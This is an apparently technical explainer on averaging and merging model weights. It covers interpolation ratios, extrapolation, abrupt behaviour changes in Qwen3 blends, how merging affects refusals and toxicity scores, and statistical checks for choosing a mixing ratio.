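| Model | ImageNet | Average of the five shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 63.4 | 48.7 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 75.9 | 44.2 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, averaged with zero-shot (α = 0.5) | 76.6 | 52.4 |
| Masked-image fine-tuning | 77.5 | 53.1 |

Averaging with the zero-shot model raised the ordinary fine-tuned model's accuracy on both ImageNet and the distribution shifts. For the masked-image model, only ratios close to α = 1 raised accuracy on the shifts, and those ratios lowered ImageNet accuracy.

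Xiao and colleagues suggest that their training may have moved the weights out of the basin that CLIP shares with most of its fine-tuned versions, but they didn't measure a barrier, and the result could occur without one. The masked-image model beats the zero-shot model on both ImageNet and the shifts, so the mean of the two models' accuracies is only 70.5 on ImageNet and 50.9 on the shifts. The weight-averaged model at α = 0.5 could score several points above those means and still do worse than the masked-image model. There was also less lost accuracy to recover, since the training had already kept the model's representations close to the original's.

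### Training for too long

Longer fine-tuning can make a model less suitable for merging. In *Are we Merging the Right Models?*, Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler (2026) fine-tuned Qwen 3.5 models with 0.8, 2 and 4 billion parameters to specialize in mathematics, code, instruction following, multilingual tasks or safety. They found the training length at which each specialist's loss on held-out examples was lowest. They saved checkpoints from a quarter of that length to five times it, and merged the five specialists at each stage.

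Plain averaging worked best when the specialists' training stopped early. When they trained for five times the best length, the merged models lost 14 to 23 points of average accuracy. TIES usually did better with longer training. On school mathematics problems, the plain average of the 4B specialists fell from 64.8% with the shortest training to 20.3% with the longest, while TIES rose from 60.3% to a peak of 66.7% at three times the best length.

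The loss barrier between pairs of specialists grew with training but stayed below 0.35, which is small compared with the barriers of 3.7 to 8.1 between separately pretrained language models. Kozodoi and colleagues therefore blame noise in the weight changes rather than a lost connection between the models. They say TIES removes much of this noise by discarding small and conflicting changes.

The plain averages are suspiciously bad. The 4B model solved 61.6% of the mathematics problems before any fine-tuning, and the worst average scored 41 points lower. One possible cause is how the experiment combined its LoRA adapters, which store each weight change as a product of two matrices. Averaging the matrices separately does not average the changes. For example, if two changes are 2 × 3 = 6 and 4 × 1 = 4, their average is 5, but averaging the factors first gives 3 × 2 = 6. Kozodoi and colleagues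 don't specify which calculation they used, so this is a guess.

They also kept the learning rate constant so that the specialists would overfit. Lowering it gradually, as is usual, might have done less damage. In the model soup experiments, high learning rates could also create a barrier between models. Kozodoi and colleagues report that an earlier study of CLIP and T5 found that long training hurt both TIES and plain averaging. None of these experiments averaged a model with its own starting point, but they give a developer a reason to save several checkpoints and test merges with each, since the checkpoint that scores best on its own may not produce the best average.

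### Going past the aligned model

Setting α above 1 exaggerates the changes that training made. Hu and colleagues tried this with Gemma-3-12B, starting from the base model:

| α | IFEval (%) | MATH level 5 (%) | MMLU-Pro accuracy (%) | MMLU-Pro ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base) | 19.4 | 16.3 | 42.4 | 0.024 |
| 1 (instruct) | 77.1 | 55.8 | 39.8 | 0.533 |
| 1.1 | 75.4 | 55.1 | 38.4 | 0.548 |
| 1.2 | 71.4 | 52.8 | 36.7 | 0.565 |
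| 1.5 | 58.8 | 33.9 | 29.5 | 0.608 |
| 2.0 | 10.3 | 0.6 | 11.6 | 0.672 |

Doubling the weight changes from instruction tuning makes the model worse than the base model on every measure in the table. Its MMLU-Pro accuracy is close to random guessing, yet if it is overconfident throughout, its average confidence is about 79%.

*Model Extrapolation Expedites Alignment* (2024), by Zheng and colleagues, reports the opposite result. Their method, ExPO, also extrapolates beyond an aligned model, but improved existing models of various sizes. It needs no training. The developer only has to choose how far to extrapolate, and can tune this for a 7-billion-parameter model on one graphics card with 24 GB of memory.

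The starting model may explain much of the difference. Hu and colleagues extrapolated from the base model, which exaggerates everything Google did after pretraining. ExPO extrapolates from the SFT model, so it exaggerates only the preference training.

Suppose the task vector from preference training is a tenth as long as the whole change from base model to assistant. Doubling it would then move the weights only as far as raising α from 1 to 1.1 did in the Gemma experiment, where that increase lowered the IFEval score by less than two points. The gap between the model's actual outputs and a linear prediction grows with the square of the distance, so if the curvature is similar in both directions, doubling the task vector would produce about a hundredth of the gap that doubling the whole change does.

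The best α also depends on how far training moved the weights. If the best point on the line is 10 units from the SFT model and training moved the weights 7 units, the best α is 10/7, or about 1.43. If training moved them 12 units, the best α is 0.83, and extrapolating makes the model worse. Gemma's assistant seems to be near the peak already, with a MATH score of 55.8% at α = 1 and 55.1% at both 0.9 and 1.1. A model that had only a short or cautious round of DPO is more likely to benefit from extrapolation.

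A direct test would extrapolate the same assistant from both its base model and its SFT model. Extrapolation moves away from the earlier model, so a developer should expect it to increase an alignment tax, even where it raises preference scores. Gemma's accuracy and calibration on MMLU-Pro worsened with every step.

### Averages that switch behaviour abruptly

Some pairs of models have usable averages along most of the line, but behaviour changes suddenly over a narrow range of ratios. The clearest examples come from averaging two kinds of Qwen3 assistant. The instruct model answers directly, while the thinking model first writes out its reasoning and ends it with a special marker. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Model Interpolation for Efficient Reasoning*, measured the accuracy and length of the replies at several ratios. These are their results for the 4B models, where α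 is the share of the thinking model and AIME 2025 is a mathematics competition:

| α | AIME 2025 (%) | Tokens per AIME reply | IFEval (%) | Tokens per IFEval reply | IFEval replies with the end-of-thinking marker (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (instruct) | 46.6 | 15,097 | 83.5 | 1,174 | 0.0 |
| 0.2 | 52.2 | 16,794 | 79.7 | 4,933 | 0.0 |
| 0.4 | 55.8 | 12,448 | 70.2 | 6,492 | 1.6 |
| 0.5 | 62.5 | 11,189 | 68.8 | 2,932 | 69.9 |
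| 0.6 | 71.0 | 12,681 | 85.9 | 1,445 | 99.6 |
| 0.8 | 80.5 | 17,574 | 86.9 | 1,556 | 99.9 |
| 1 (thinking) | 80.4 | 22,813 | 86.6 | 2,091 | 100.0 |

At α = 0.5, the averaged model scores almost 15 points below the weaker of the two original models on IFEval. This is an error barrier of 16 points by the usual definition, but it disappears by α = 0.6. At α = 0.8, the averaged model matches the thinking model on both IFEval and AIME, and uses 23% fewer tokens on AIME.

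Wu and colleagues attribute the drop to longer replies, since some IFEval prompts limit the length. One of their examples suggests another cause. The prompt asked the model to reply with one of three phrases. At α = 0.4, the model reasoned at length, as the thinking model does, but ended its reasoning with a tool-call marker instead of the correct one. A scoring program that looks for the correct marker would treat the reasoning as part of the answer, so some of the drop may come from a single wrong token. For the same reason, the share of replies with the correct marker underestimates how often these averaged models reason at length.

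A jump like this doesn't require a sudden change inside the network. Suppose the model's preference for the correct marker over the alternatives grows steadily with α. The probability of choosing it is then

p(α) = 1 / (1 + exp(−s·(α − α₀)))

where s is the rate of growth and α₀ is the ratio at which the probability reaches one half. With s = 48 and α₀ = 0.483, the formula gives 1.8% at α = 0.4, 69% at 0.5 and 99.6% at 0.6, very close to the IFEval results. Fitting two numbers to three informative measurements proves little, but it shows how a steady change in the model's scores can look like a switch.

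Lan, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Thinking Spectrum*, studied the same pair and a larger pair with 30 billion parameters. They expected a barrier because the models are unusually far apart. The distance between the 4B models is 7.9% of the length of the instruct model's weight vector, and the distance between the 30B models is 3.8%, compared with about 0.6% for two pairs known to merge well. None of the plain averages collapsed, although dropping half the weight differences at random and rescaling the rest, as DARE does, destroyed nearly all of the models' language ability.

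Lan and colleagues then tested ratios from 0.60 to 0.70 in steps of 0.01, with 20 runs at each. The 30B models' scores rose mainly between 0.60 and 0.63 on AIME 2024, and between 0.61 and 0.65 on the harder AIME 2025. On HMMT 2025, the hardest of the three, scores began to improve clearly only around 0.69.

One proposed explanation is that averaging approximates checkpoints along a training path from the instruct model to the thinking model, although Qwen's developers didn't train the models this way. A simpler explanation is that harder problems need more correct steps in a row. If the chance of getting each step right rises from 90% to 99%, success on a 10-step problem rises from 35% to 90%. On a 50-step problem it rises from 0.5% to 61%, and most of that improvement comes as the chance per step approaches 99%.

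Wu and colleagues put the main change in the 4B models between α = 0.4 and 0.6, while Lan and colleagues put it between 0.6 and 0.7. Part of the difference may come from what they measured, since the position of a jump depends on the test as well as the models. In Wu and colleagues' results, nearly every reply has the correct marker by α = 0.6, but AIME accuracy rises by another 9.5 points between 0.6 and 0.8.

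Changing the merging method doesn't seem to remove the dip. Wu and colleagues' SLERP merge scored 62.6% on AIME and 68.7% on IFEval, almost the same as the equal average. Lan and colleagues also found lower creative-writing scores at some ratios, but they attribute most of the decline to inconsistent formatting rather than worse writing.

### Pairs with no sensible average

Linear interpolation works only if each weight in one model has a counterpart with the same role in the other. Models with different layer sizes can't be interpolated directly because their weights don't correspond one to one. If two models have the same design but were pretrained separately, their weights usually need to be matched up before averaging.

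A changed vocabulary can cause a similar problem in the embeddings. A language model stores each token's embedding in a numbered row. If row 500 belongs to "river" in one model and "invoice" in the other, the average represents neither word. The damage from a few mismatched rows would depend on how often those tokens appear. When the later model only adds tokens at the end, a developer can average the shared rows and copy the new ones. This reasoning is based on how embeddings work, not on a merging experiment.

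A base model may have a row for a chat marker, such as the one that opens a user's turn, but little training on how to use it, so averaging dilutes what the assistant learned about that marker. This might contribute to the poor instruction following of some blends of base and instruction-tuned models. Copying the marker rows from the assistant instead of averaging them would be an easy experiment.

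The distance between two models is a poor guide to whether their average will work. Wu and colleagues also averaged the 4B thinking model with the Qwen3 base model and with an older hybrid model that can either reason first or answer directly. On their measure of difference, the base and hybrid models are almost equally far from the thinking model (0.0638 and 0.0633), and more than twice as far from it as the instruct model is (0.0269). At α = 0.8, the average with the hybrid model scored 81.9% on AIME 2025, compared with 67.7% for the base model average. The lower score may still beat the chord, which would be 64.3% if the base model solved no problems.

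Mixture-of-experts models might be especially hard to average. Each expert layer contains many small subnetworks, called experts, and a router chooses a few for each token. A small change in the router's weights can change which experts it picks, so the output can jump even when the weights change smoothly. Separately trained models would also have their experts in different orders.

The 30B Qwen3 instruct and thinking models merge well even though they are mixture-of-experts models. At α = 0.9, the merged model scored 86.0% on AIME 2025, compared with 62.0% for the instruct model and 85.0% for the thinking model. Their shared ancestry probably keeps their experts in the same order. Merging could still fail for a pair that had shared less training, but neither study tested one.

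### Checking the line against the chord

A developer can detect most of these failures with a short test:

1. Check that both models have the same architecture and token numbering. Use the later model's prompt format at every ratio.
2. Test both originals and a few averages, such as α = 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8. Include the skill to recover, the skill that alignment added, and at least one test of written replies.
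3. Subtract the chord from each score:

D(α) = S(α) − [(1 − α)·S(0) + α·S(1)]

Here S is the score on one test, and a positive D means that the average beats the chord. These are the values of D, in points, for the Qwen3-4B models and for Hu and colleagues' SLERP blends of Llama-3.1-8B:

| Models and test | α = 0.2 | α = 0.4 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.6 | α = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, AIME 2025 | −1.2 | −4.3 | −1.0 | +4.1 | +6.9 |
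| Qwen3-4B, IFEval | −4.4 | −14.5 | −16.3 | +0.5 | +0.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU-Pro | +0.5 | +1.3 | +1.3 | +1.2 | +0.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IFEval | −6.0 | −12.8 | −16.7 | −21.2 | −27.4 |

The Qwen pair beats the chord on both tests at α = 0.8, but someone who tested it only at α = 0.5 would probably give up on it. The Llama blends have a severe loss of instruction following that testing only on MMLU-Pro would miss. Even at α = 0.9, their IFEval score is 39.2%, 27 points below the chord's 66.5%.

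If an average falls below the chord on only one test, the next step is to read some of its replies to check for a wrong marker or prompt format, which is much easier to fix than a barrier. Testing α = 0.99 is also useful, because a large difference from the later model at that ratio would suggest an error in the evaluation. If every average falls below the chord on every test that matters, the developer would do better to keep the two models separate.

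## What averaging does to safety behaviour

Moving an assistant's weights back towards its base model can undo safety training along with the side effects a developer wants to remove. The loss of safety doesn't reliably follow the mixing ratio. In one experiment, a blend at α = 0.9 lost two thirds of the assistant's gain on a toxicity test but almost none of its ability to follow instructions. Averaging can also restore safety if the earlier of the two models is the safer one.

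### The ToxiGen and WMDP sweep

Hu and colleagues ran two safety tests on Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B, each blended with its base model. ToxiGen is a machine-generated collection of hateful and harmless statements, and a higher score is better. WMDP consists of multiple-choice questions about knowledge that could help someone make weapons or carry out cyberattacks, so a lower score is better.

| α | Gemma, ToxiGen | Gemma, WMDP | Qwen, ToxiGen | Qwen, WMDP |
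|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base) | 43.2 | 56.2 | 60.3 | 60.8 |
| 0.3 | 43.2 | 57.8 | 58.0 | 60.8 |
| 0.5 | 43.3 | 58.8 | 58.5 | 62.1 |
| 0.7 | 54.6 | 58.5 | 58.3 | 62.5 |
| 0.9 | 58.2 | 58.3 | 58.1 | 62.1 |
| 1 (instruct) | 86.4 | 56.4 | 82.8 | 58.4 |

Alignment raised Gemma's ToxiGen score by 43.2 points, and moving the weights a tenth of the way back to the base model loses 28.2 of them. A proportional loss would be 4.3 points. IFEval falls by less than one point at the same ratio, so a developer who checked only instruction following would miss the ToxiGen drop. Qwen loses its whole ToxiGen gain at α = 0.9 and ends up 2.2 points below its base model.

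It is less clear what was lost. Hu and colleagues describe ToxiGen as a test of generated toxicity, but its creators built it for detecting hate speech. The usual version in the evaluation software Hu and colleagues used scores the model's yes-or-no answers on whether statements are hateful.

The scores appear to come from a yes-or-no test. Gemma scores exactly 43.2 at α = 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, probably because all four models gave nearly every statement the same answer. If always giving one answer scores 43.2, always giving the other scores 56.8. Every Qwen blend scores within three points of 56.8, as do the Gemma blends at α = 0.8 and 0.9. Many of the blends may therefore have barely distinguished hateful statements from harmless ones. That would matter for content moderation, but it doesn't show that the blends write more hateful text or refuse fewer harmful requests.

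The sudden rise at α = 1 is also suspicious. Both models' scores change by only 0.1 between α = 0.8 and 0.9, then rise by 25 to 28 points. Inconsistent prompting might explain both this rise and the similar jump in calibration error, although Gemma's IFEval scores show no such jump.

WMDP measures a model's hazardous knowledge, not its willingness to share it, so a model could refuse every dangerous request and still score highly. Alignment hardly changed Gemma's score, so merging had almost no change to reverse. All nine Gemma blends score slightly higher than either original model, as do the Qwen blends from α = 0.4 upwards. The same blends tend to do better on MMLU-Pro, so this is probably the usual accuracy gain from averaging, although a gain is undesirable on WMDP.

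Neither test measures refusals. The StrongReject results in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* come closer to doing so. The six merged models in that paper kept just under half of the safety gain on average, but the paper doesn't state the merge ratio.

### The "safety floor" argument

Hu and colleagues argue that the base model is a "safety floor", so any merge of the two models is at least as safe as the base model alone. They also argue that merging creates no new risk for the community because the base model is already public.

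The argument that publishing an averaged model adds little new risk is reasonable when both sets of original weights are public. Someone intent on misuse could already download the two models and average them, or use the base model directly.

Some merges may still be less safe than their base model. All nine Qwen blends score below their base model on ToxiGen, and most blends score above their base models on WMDP. These differences are at most 2.6 points, and some may be noise. But averages can score above or below both originals on other tests, and the same could happen with safety.

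A base model is also hard to misuse partly because it is bad at following instructions, but the Gemma blend at α = 0.9 follows them almost as well as the assistant does. As an invented example, suppose a base model goes along with 90% of harmful requests but gives usable answers to only a tenth of those, or 9% of all harmful requests. The assistant goes along with 2% and answers them all well. A blend that goes along with 30% and answers four fifths of those well would give usable answers to 24%, far more than either original model. A test that only counts refusals would still rank this blend as much safer than the base model.

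When a developer is about to replace an assistant with a blend, the right safety comparison is between the blend and that assistant, not the base model, which the product's users never had. The argument also doesn't apply to a company that keeps its base model private. Hu and colleagues don't use it to justify deployment, and they warn that any blend needs thorough safety testing first.

### Restoring safety after task fine-tuning

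Fine-tuning an assistant on harmless material, such as mathematics problems, can weaken its refusals. In *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging*, Farn, Su and colleagues (2025) average the fine-tuned model with the assistant it started from. Here the earlier model has the safety training, so lowering α restores safety instead of diluting it. The method needs no safety data. Farn and colleagues point out that developers rarely release their original safety training data and the available substitutes are usually worse.

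In *SafeMERGE*, Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025) tested this approach alongside their own. They fine-tuned four assistants with LoRA on either GSM8K or PubMedQA, a set of biomedical research questions. They gave each model harmful requests from DirectHarm and used a classifier, Llama Guard 3, to count unsafe replies. Each score cell lists the scores for the original assistant, the fine-tuned model and the model made by averaging their weights. The last two columns are calculated from those scores.

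| Model and task | Task accuracy (%) | Unsafe replies (%) | Task gain kept | Added harm removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, GSM8K | 22.7 / 27.4 / 25.9 | 5.0 / 27.8 / 9.5 | 69% | 80% |
| Llama 2 7B, PubMedQA | 55.2 / 72.6 / 64.5 | 5.0 / 12.5 / 8.1 | 53% | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 73.8 / 78.2 / 77.1 | 11.3 / 28.3 / 13.5 | 74% | 87% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, PubMedQA | 74.4 / 78.8 / 77.4 | 11.3 / 23.5 / 14.2 | 68% | 76% |
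| Qwen2 7B, GSM8K | 58.4 / 70.1 / 69.3 | 18.2 / 25.3 / 17.4 | 93% | 111% |
| Qwen2 7B, PubMedQA | 73.6 / 79.6 / 78.5 | 18.2 / 26.0 / 17.6 | 82% | 108% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K | 54.6 / 77.0 / 65.7 | 14.2 / 22.1 / 17.7 | 50% | 56% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, PubMedQA | 73.2 / 78.8 / 77.6 | 14.2 / 20.2 / 14.9 | 79% | 88% |

Averaging a fine-tuned model's weights with those of the assistant it was trained from removed more than half of the harm added by fine-tuning in all eight cases and kept at least half of the new skill. Every average beat the chord baseline, though only narrowly for Qwen2.5 on GSM8K.

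A short LoRA run probably moves the weights much less than full instruction tuning, which may be why these averages behave better than the Gemma and Qwen blends on ToxiGen. Djuhera and colleagues ran this method to compare it with their own, so more careful tuning might improve it.

### Merging only the layers that need it

Averaging every layer also weakens the new skill in layers where fine-tuning did no harm to safety. SafeMERGE tries to avoid this:

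1. Train a second LoRA adapter on up to 2,500 examples from a public safety dataset. The same adapter can serve for every later task.
2. In each layer, measure how much the task adapter's change overlaps with the change that alignment made.
3. If the overlap is below a threshold, average the task adapter's change with the safety adapter's. Otherwise leave the layer alone.

Let V be the assistant's weights minus the base model's in one layer, and Δ the task adapter's change there. The overlap is

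ρ = cos(Δ, C·Δ), where C = V·Vᵀ / ‖V‖

Multiplying by C emphasises the part of Δ that lies along the directions in which alignment moved the layer. Thresholds between 0.6 and 0.8 worked best.

Djuhera and colleagues describe a low ρ as a sign that a layer has moved away from safety or against it. The formula doesn't quite support this, because ρ is the same for a change and its opposite. It measures how much the changes from fine-tuning and alignment overlap, not whether fine-tuning strengthened or weakened alignment.

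The choice of layers seems to matter, though. Choosing them by ρ gave Llama 3.1 an accuracy of 78.5% on GSM8K and cut unsafe replies from 28.3% to 8.8%. Choosing them by how far the weights had moved instead lowered accuracy to 42.1%, far below even the original assistant's.

That 8.8% is lower than the original assistant's 11.3%, and SafeMERGE beat the original on this measure in six of the eight cases. It must therefore be adding safety training as well as recovering what fine-tuning removed, so comparing it with a method that uses no safety data is a little unfair.

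A closer comparison is SafeInstruct, which mixes safety examples into the fine-tuning data. SafeMERGE had higher task accuracy in all eight cases, but only by about one point or less. It gave fewer unsafe replies in seven cases, by 2 to 5.5 points, and tied in the other.

### Adding alignment to a specialist

Some specialist models never had safety training. *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs* (Thakkar, Fournier and colleagues, 2025) adds the task vector of Meta's official assistant to medical and financial models built from the Llama 3 8B base model, keeping the specialist and assistant vectors at full strength.

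The safety columns give the percentage of replies that a classifier judged safe, first on red-team prompts, which people wrote to provoke harmful replies, and then on BeaverTails, another prompt collection.

| Model | Domain score | Red-team prompts | BeaverTails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical specialist | 61.4 | 29.7 | 67.8 |
| Medical specialist plus alignment | 61.3 | 98.3 | 99.7 |
| Financial specialist | 74.5 | 53.0 | 79.7 |
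| Financial specialist plus alignment | 74.1 | 97.9 | 99.7 |
| Official assistant | 58.1 (medicine), 70.8 (finance) | 98.8 | 99.3 |

The merged models are almost exactly as safe as the assistant and lose less than half a point on the domain score. Full preference training of the medical model gave worse results on both measures, with 89.6% safe replies on BeaverTails and a domain score of 58.6. A better training set might have improved those results.

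The method doesn't work for every specialist model. It improved the safety of Qwen2.5's coding model with little loss of coding ability, but made the mathematics model worse at both safety and mathematics. Thakkar and colleagues suggest that reasoning skills are more sensitive to weight changes.

They also interpolated between the medical specialist and the assistant with SLERP. The safety score was 79.4 when the assistant's share was 30% and 88.5 when it was 70%. If these are red-team scores, as they appear to be, a straight line between the two original models' scores would give only about 50 and 78, so the merged models were much safer than the mixing ratio would suggest. The opposite happened on ToxiGen.

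Both patterns could occur if refusal works like a threshold. Suppose the chance that a model refuses a request follows the S-shaped curve that fitted the end-of-thinking marker in the Qwen3 merges, with s = 10. If the midpoint for blatant requests is α₀ = 0.3, an equal average refuses 88% of them. If the midpoint for disguised requests is 0.8, the same model refuses only 5%, while the full assistant refuses 88%. Averaging would then look almost harmless on a test of only blatant requests. This is only an illustration, but it is a good reason not to infer how often a model refuses one kind of request from how often it refuses another.

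### When one of the models is unsafe

Merging a misaligned model with well-aligned ones can also compromise the safety of the result, as Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues (2024) found in *Model Merging and Safety Alignment*. They propose generating safety examples and using them to set the merge weights, so that the weights are chosen for safety as well as skill.

Giving the unsafe model a small share of the merge does not reliably protect safety behaviour, because a long task vector can still dominate the result. The refusal vector seems to have done this in Choudhary and colleagues' work.

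*When Skills Meet Safety* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports that merging in a harmless model can also affect safety, and that the effect depends on the starting model. It also reports that refusal tests with fixed prompts don't predict how well a merged model withstands attacks that adapt to it. The repair results therefore don't show developers how well the repaired models would withstand such attacks, because Djuhera and colleagues tested only direct requests, not attempts to get around refusals, and Thakkar and colleagues also used fixed prompts.

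### Safety tests to repeat after a merge

Safety results for the original models don't carry over to an average of them. At a minimum, a developer should repeat these tests:

| Test | Why the old result isn't enough |
|---|---|
| Direct harmful requests | Averaging can dilute refusals |
| Attempts to get around refusals | A merge can pass the direct test and fail this one |
| Harmless requests that resemble harmful ones | A merge can refuse too much |
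| Recognising harmful content | This skill can disappear while refusals survive |
| Hazardous knowledge | Averages can know slightly more than either original |

The direct requests should come from more than one collection. Thakkar and colleagues found that the same Llama 3 base model gave safe replies to 71% of the BeaverTails prompts but only 23% of the red-team prompts. Someone should also read a sample of the replies, since an incoherent answer can count as safe. For medical models, *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* also treats factual accuracy and expressing uncertainty appropriately as safety properties, so those should be retested.

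The merged model should be compared with the assistant it will replace, using the same prompts and settings for both. Even a small later change to α requires repeating the tests. Gemma's ToxiGen score, for example, rose by nearly nine points between α = 0.6 and 0.7, and by 28 between 0.9 and 1.

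## Choosing the ratio and checking that the gain is real

Recommendations for the mixing ratio range from 0.2 to 0.9, partly because researchers averaged very different pairs of models, so developers have to search for a ratio that suits their own pair. If they compare many blends on noisy tests, they can easily choose one that scored well by chance, or one that has lost a skill they didn't test.

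### Recommended ratios and their endpoints

| Study | Model at α = 0 | Model at α = 1 | Suggested α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wortsman and colleagues | Zero-shot CLIP | CLIP fine-tuned on ImageNet | 0.5 |
| Lin and colleagues | SFT model | The same model after RLHF | 0.2 |
| Hu and colleagues | Base model | Released assistant | 0.4–0.5 on knowledge tests |
| Hugging Face (SmolLM3) | Mid-training checkpoint | Average of the APO checkpoints | 0.9 |

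The same α can preserve very different shares of the improvement from later training. At α = 0.5, CLIP keeps all of its improvement on ImageNet, while Gemma-3-12B keeps only 49% of its improvement on IFEval. Hu and colleagues still suggest 0.5 as a default.

In Lin and colleagues' paper, an α of 0.2 means a mostly pre-RLHF model, unless the code reverses the formula. Their formulas consistently multiply the RLHF weights by α, and their appendix puts the SFT model at the start of the interpolation line and the RLHF model at the end. However, they report that 0.2 reduces the alignment tax without lowering the reward, which would be less surprising if α were the share of the earlier model. Testing both 0.2 and 0.8 takes little extra work and guards against using the wrong ratio.

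They also averaged only the linear layers, such as the attention projections, so a tool that averages every weight won't produce quite the same model at the same ratio.

### A selection procedure

A developer can choose a ratio in five steps:

1. List the skills to recover, the behaviour that alignment added (including safety), and anything else users rely on. For each, write down the largest acceptable loss compared with the aligned model.
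2. Split the test questions into a development set and a held-out set.
3. Evaluate ratios from 0.1 to 0.9 on the development set, with smaller steps where scores change quickly.
4. Discard every ratio that breaks a limit. Of the rest, choose the one that recovers the most, or keep the aligned model if nothing is left.
5. Evaluate the chosen blend and the aligned model once on the held-out set.

If the blend fails the last step, the developer shouldn't try the next-best ratio on the same questions, because that would turn them into development data.

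The choice of ratio depends heavily on how much loss is acceptable on other benchmarks. Suppose someone wants a higher MMLU-Pro score from Gemma-3-12B and will accept a loss of three points on IFEval and three on MATH. Of the nine SLERP blends that Hu and colleagues tested, only α = 0.9 qualifies, and it gains 1.6 points on MMLU-Pro. If the IFEval limit is raised to ten points, α = 0.8 also qualifies and gains 2.3. But its IFEval loss is 9.98 points, so one more failure among the 541 prompts would have ruled it out, which shows why a limit needs some margin for noise.

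### How large a gain has to be

If a model answers a share p of n questions correctly, the standard error of its score is

SE = √( p·(1 − p) / n )

A score's standard error is roughly how much it would typically vary with a different sample of similar questions. MMLU-Pro has 12,032 questions, so at 42% accuracy the standard error is 0.45 points. The difference between two independent scores has a standard error √2 times as large, or 0.64 points. The equal blend of Gemma-3-12B scores 4.3 points higher than the assistant, which is nearly seven standard errors and clearly not noise. It scores 1.7 points higher than the base model, or 2.7 standard errors.

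GPQA is much smaller. Hu and colleagues used the settings of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models, whose version of GPQA has 1,192 questions. Their scores for the Gemma-3-12B SLERP blends fit that count, since each corresponds to a whole number of correct answers. The standard error is about 1.4 points for one score and 2 points for the difference between two scores. The best blend scores 1.1 points higher than the base model, a difference of 13 questions, which could easily be chance.

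Even that calculation is too optimistic, because the 1,192 questions include many repeats. The leaderboard combines three versions of GPQA with 546, 448 and 198 questions, and each smaller version is a subset of the larger ones. If a model always answers a repeated question the same way, the standard error of one score rises to about 2.1 points. For Llama-3.1-8B, the blend at α = 0.7 scored 33.0% and the assistant 29.1%. That gain is about two standard errors of the difference if the repeats are ignored, but only 1.3 under this assumption. When the data is split, all copies of a question should stay on the same side.

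Comparing two models question by question usually gives a smaller error, because both find many of the same questions easy or hard. Let b be the number of questions that only the blend gets right and c the number that only the other model gets right. The difference in accuracy is (b − c)/n, and its standard error is about

SE = √( b + c − (b − c)²/n ) / n

Suppose the Gemma blend got 66 GPQA questions right that the base model got wrong, and the reverse happened on 53. The gain is still 13 questions, or 1.1 points, but the standard error falls from 2 points to 0.9. That gain could still be due to chance, though a gain of three points would now be convincing. This calculation requires each model's answers to individual questions, which papers seldom publish.

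None of these errors include the variation between training runs. A large test can show that one blend is better than one aligned model, but not that averaging would help after another run with a different random seed.

### The bias from reporting the best ratio

Choosing the highest of several noisy scores favours lucky ones. Suppose nine blends are all as accurate as the aligned model, and their scores have independent errors with a standard error of 0.7 points. The largest of nine such errors averages about 1.5 standard errors, so the best blend will appear about one point better than the aligned model on average. Blends at neighbouring ratios get many of the same questions wrong, which reduces this bias, but the 1.1-point gain on GPQA is small enough that selection could explain much of it.

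Choosing a different ratio for each test adds another problem, because the resulting set of scores may not belong to any model. These are results for the Gemma-3-12B blends, in percent:

| Blend | MMLU-Pro | GPQA | IFEval | MATH level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best α for each test | 44.25 (α = 0.4) | 35.74 (α = 0.2) | 76.16 (α = 0.9) | 55.06 (α = 0.9) |
| α = 0.2 throughout | 43.94 | 35.74 | 26.62 | 26.59 |
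| α = 0.9 throughout | 41.43 | 33.05 | 76.16 | 55.06 |

Readers can see this because Hu and colleagues publish the results for every ratio. A paper that printed only the first row would describe an excellent model that is not available to download.

The bias is small when the curve is flat. For CLIP, Wortsman and colleagues report results both at a fixed α of 0.5 and at the best ratio for each test. The best ratio scores only 0.3 points higher on ImageNet and 0.5 higher on the distribution shifts. Reporting both results lets readers judge how much the choice of ratio contributed.

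### Damage that an average hides

A blend can meet a minimum for average capability and still lose one skill almost completely. *CFA* (Kumar, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows how often this happens after reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen3-VL, a family of models that read images and text, on one narrow task at a time, then tested each model on ten other benchmarks. The largest drop on a single benchmark was 67%, but the average in that run also fell by about 36%. The abstract mentions this drop alongside flat averages, which come from other runs.

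In other runs, the average changed little while the score on one benchmark fell sharply. After one model learned to plan routes on a grid, its average relative change on the ten benchmarks was +0.4%, but its score on CountBenchQA, which asks how many objects are in a picture, fell from 82.5% to 49.1%. Of the 68 runs in which the model learned its task well enough to compare, 20 had an average loss below 5% but a loss of more than 20% on their worst benchmark.

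Kumar and colleagues propose reporting a worst-k curve. If Δ_(1) is the most negative relative change, Δ_(2) the next, and so on, then

worst-k = (Δ_(1) + … + Δ_(k)) / k

For the route-planning model, worst-1 is −40.5%, worst-2 is −27.0%, worst-3 is −21.3% and worst-10 is the ordinary average of +0.4%.

They also tested averaging directly by interpolating between the original 2-billion-parameter assistant and a version trained on route planning with GSPO, a relative of GRPO. At α = 0.5, the mean of the ten scores rose from 50.8 to 53.5, but the score on RealWorldQA, a set of questions about everyday scenes, fell from 58.4 to 38.3. Both unblended models scored between 58 and 60 on that test, and the blend at α = 0.6 scored 57.6. The narrow dip resembles the one in the Qwen3 instruct and thinking blends, so the answers are worth checking for a format problem.

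The α = 0.6 blend reached 71.5% on route planning, compared with 78.7% for the unaveraged model, and lost about 10% on its worst benchmark. Content-free anchoring (CFA), the paper's own method, did better on both, with 87.0% on route planning and a worst loss of 3.5%. CFA records the original model's predictions on sequences of random tokens, then penalises changes to those predictions during training. Across three tasks and three model sizes, CFA's worst loss was 9.1% or less, while every baseline tested on the full set had a worst loss of at least 36%. Like replay, CFA is an option only for a developer who can still change the training.

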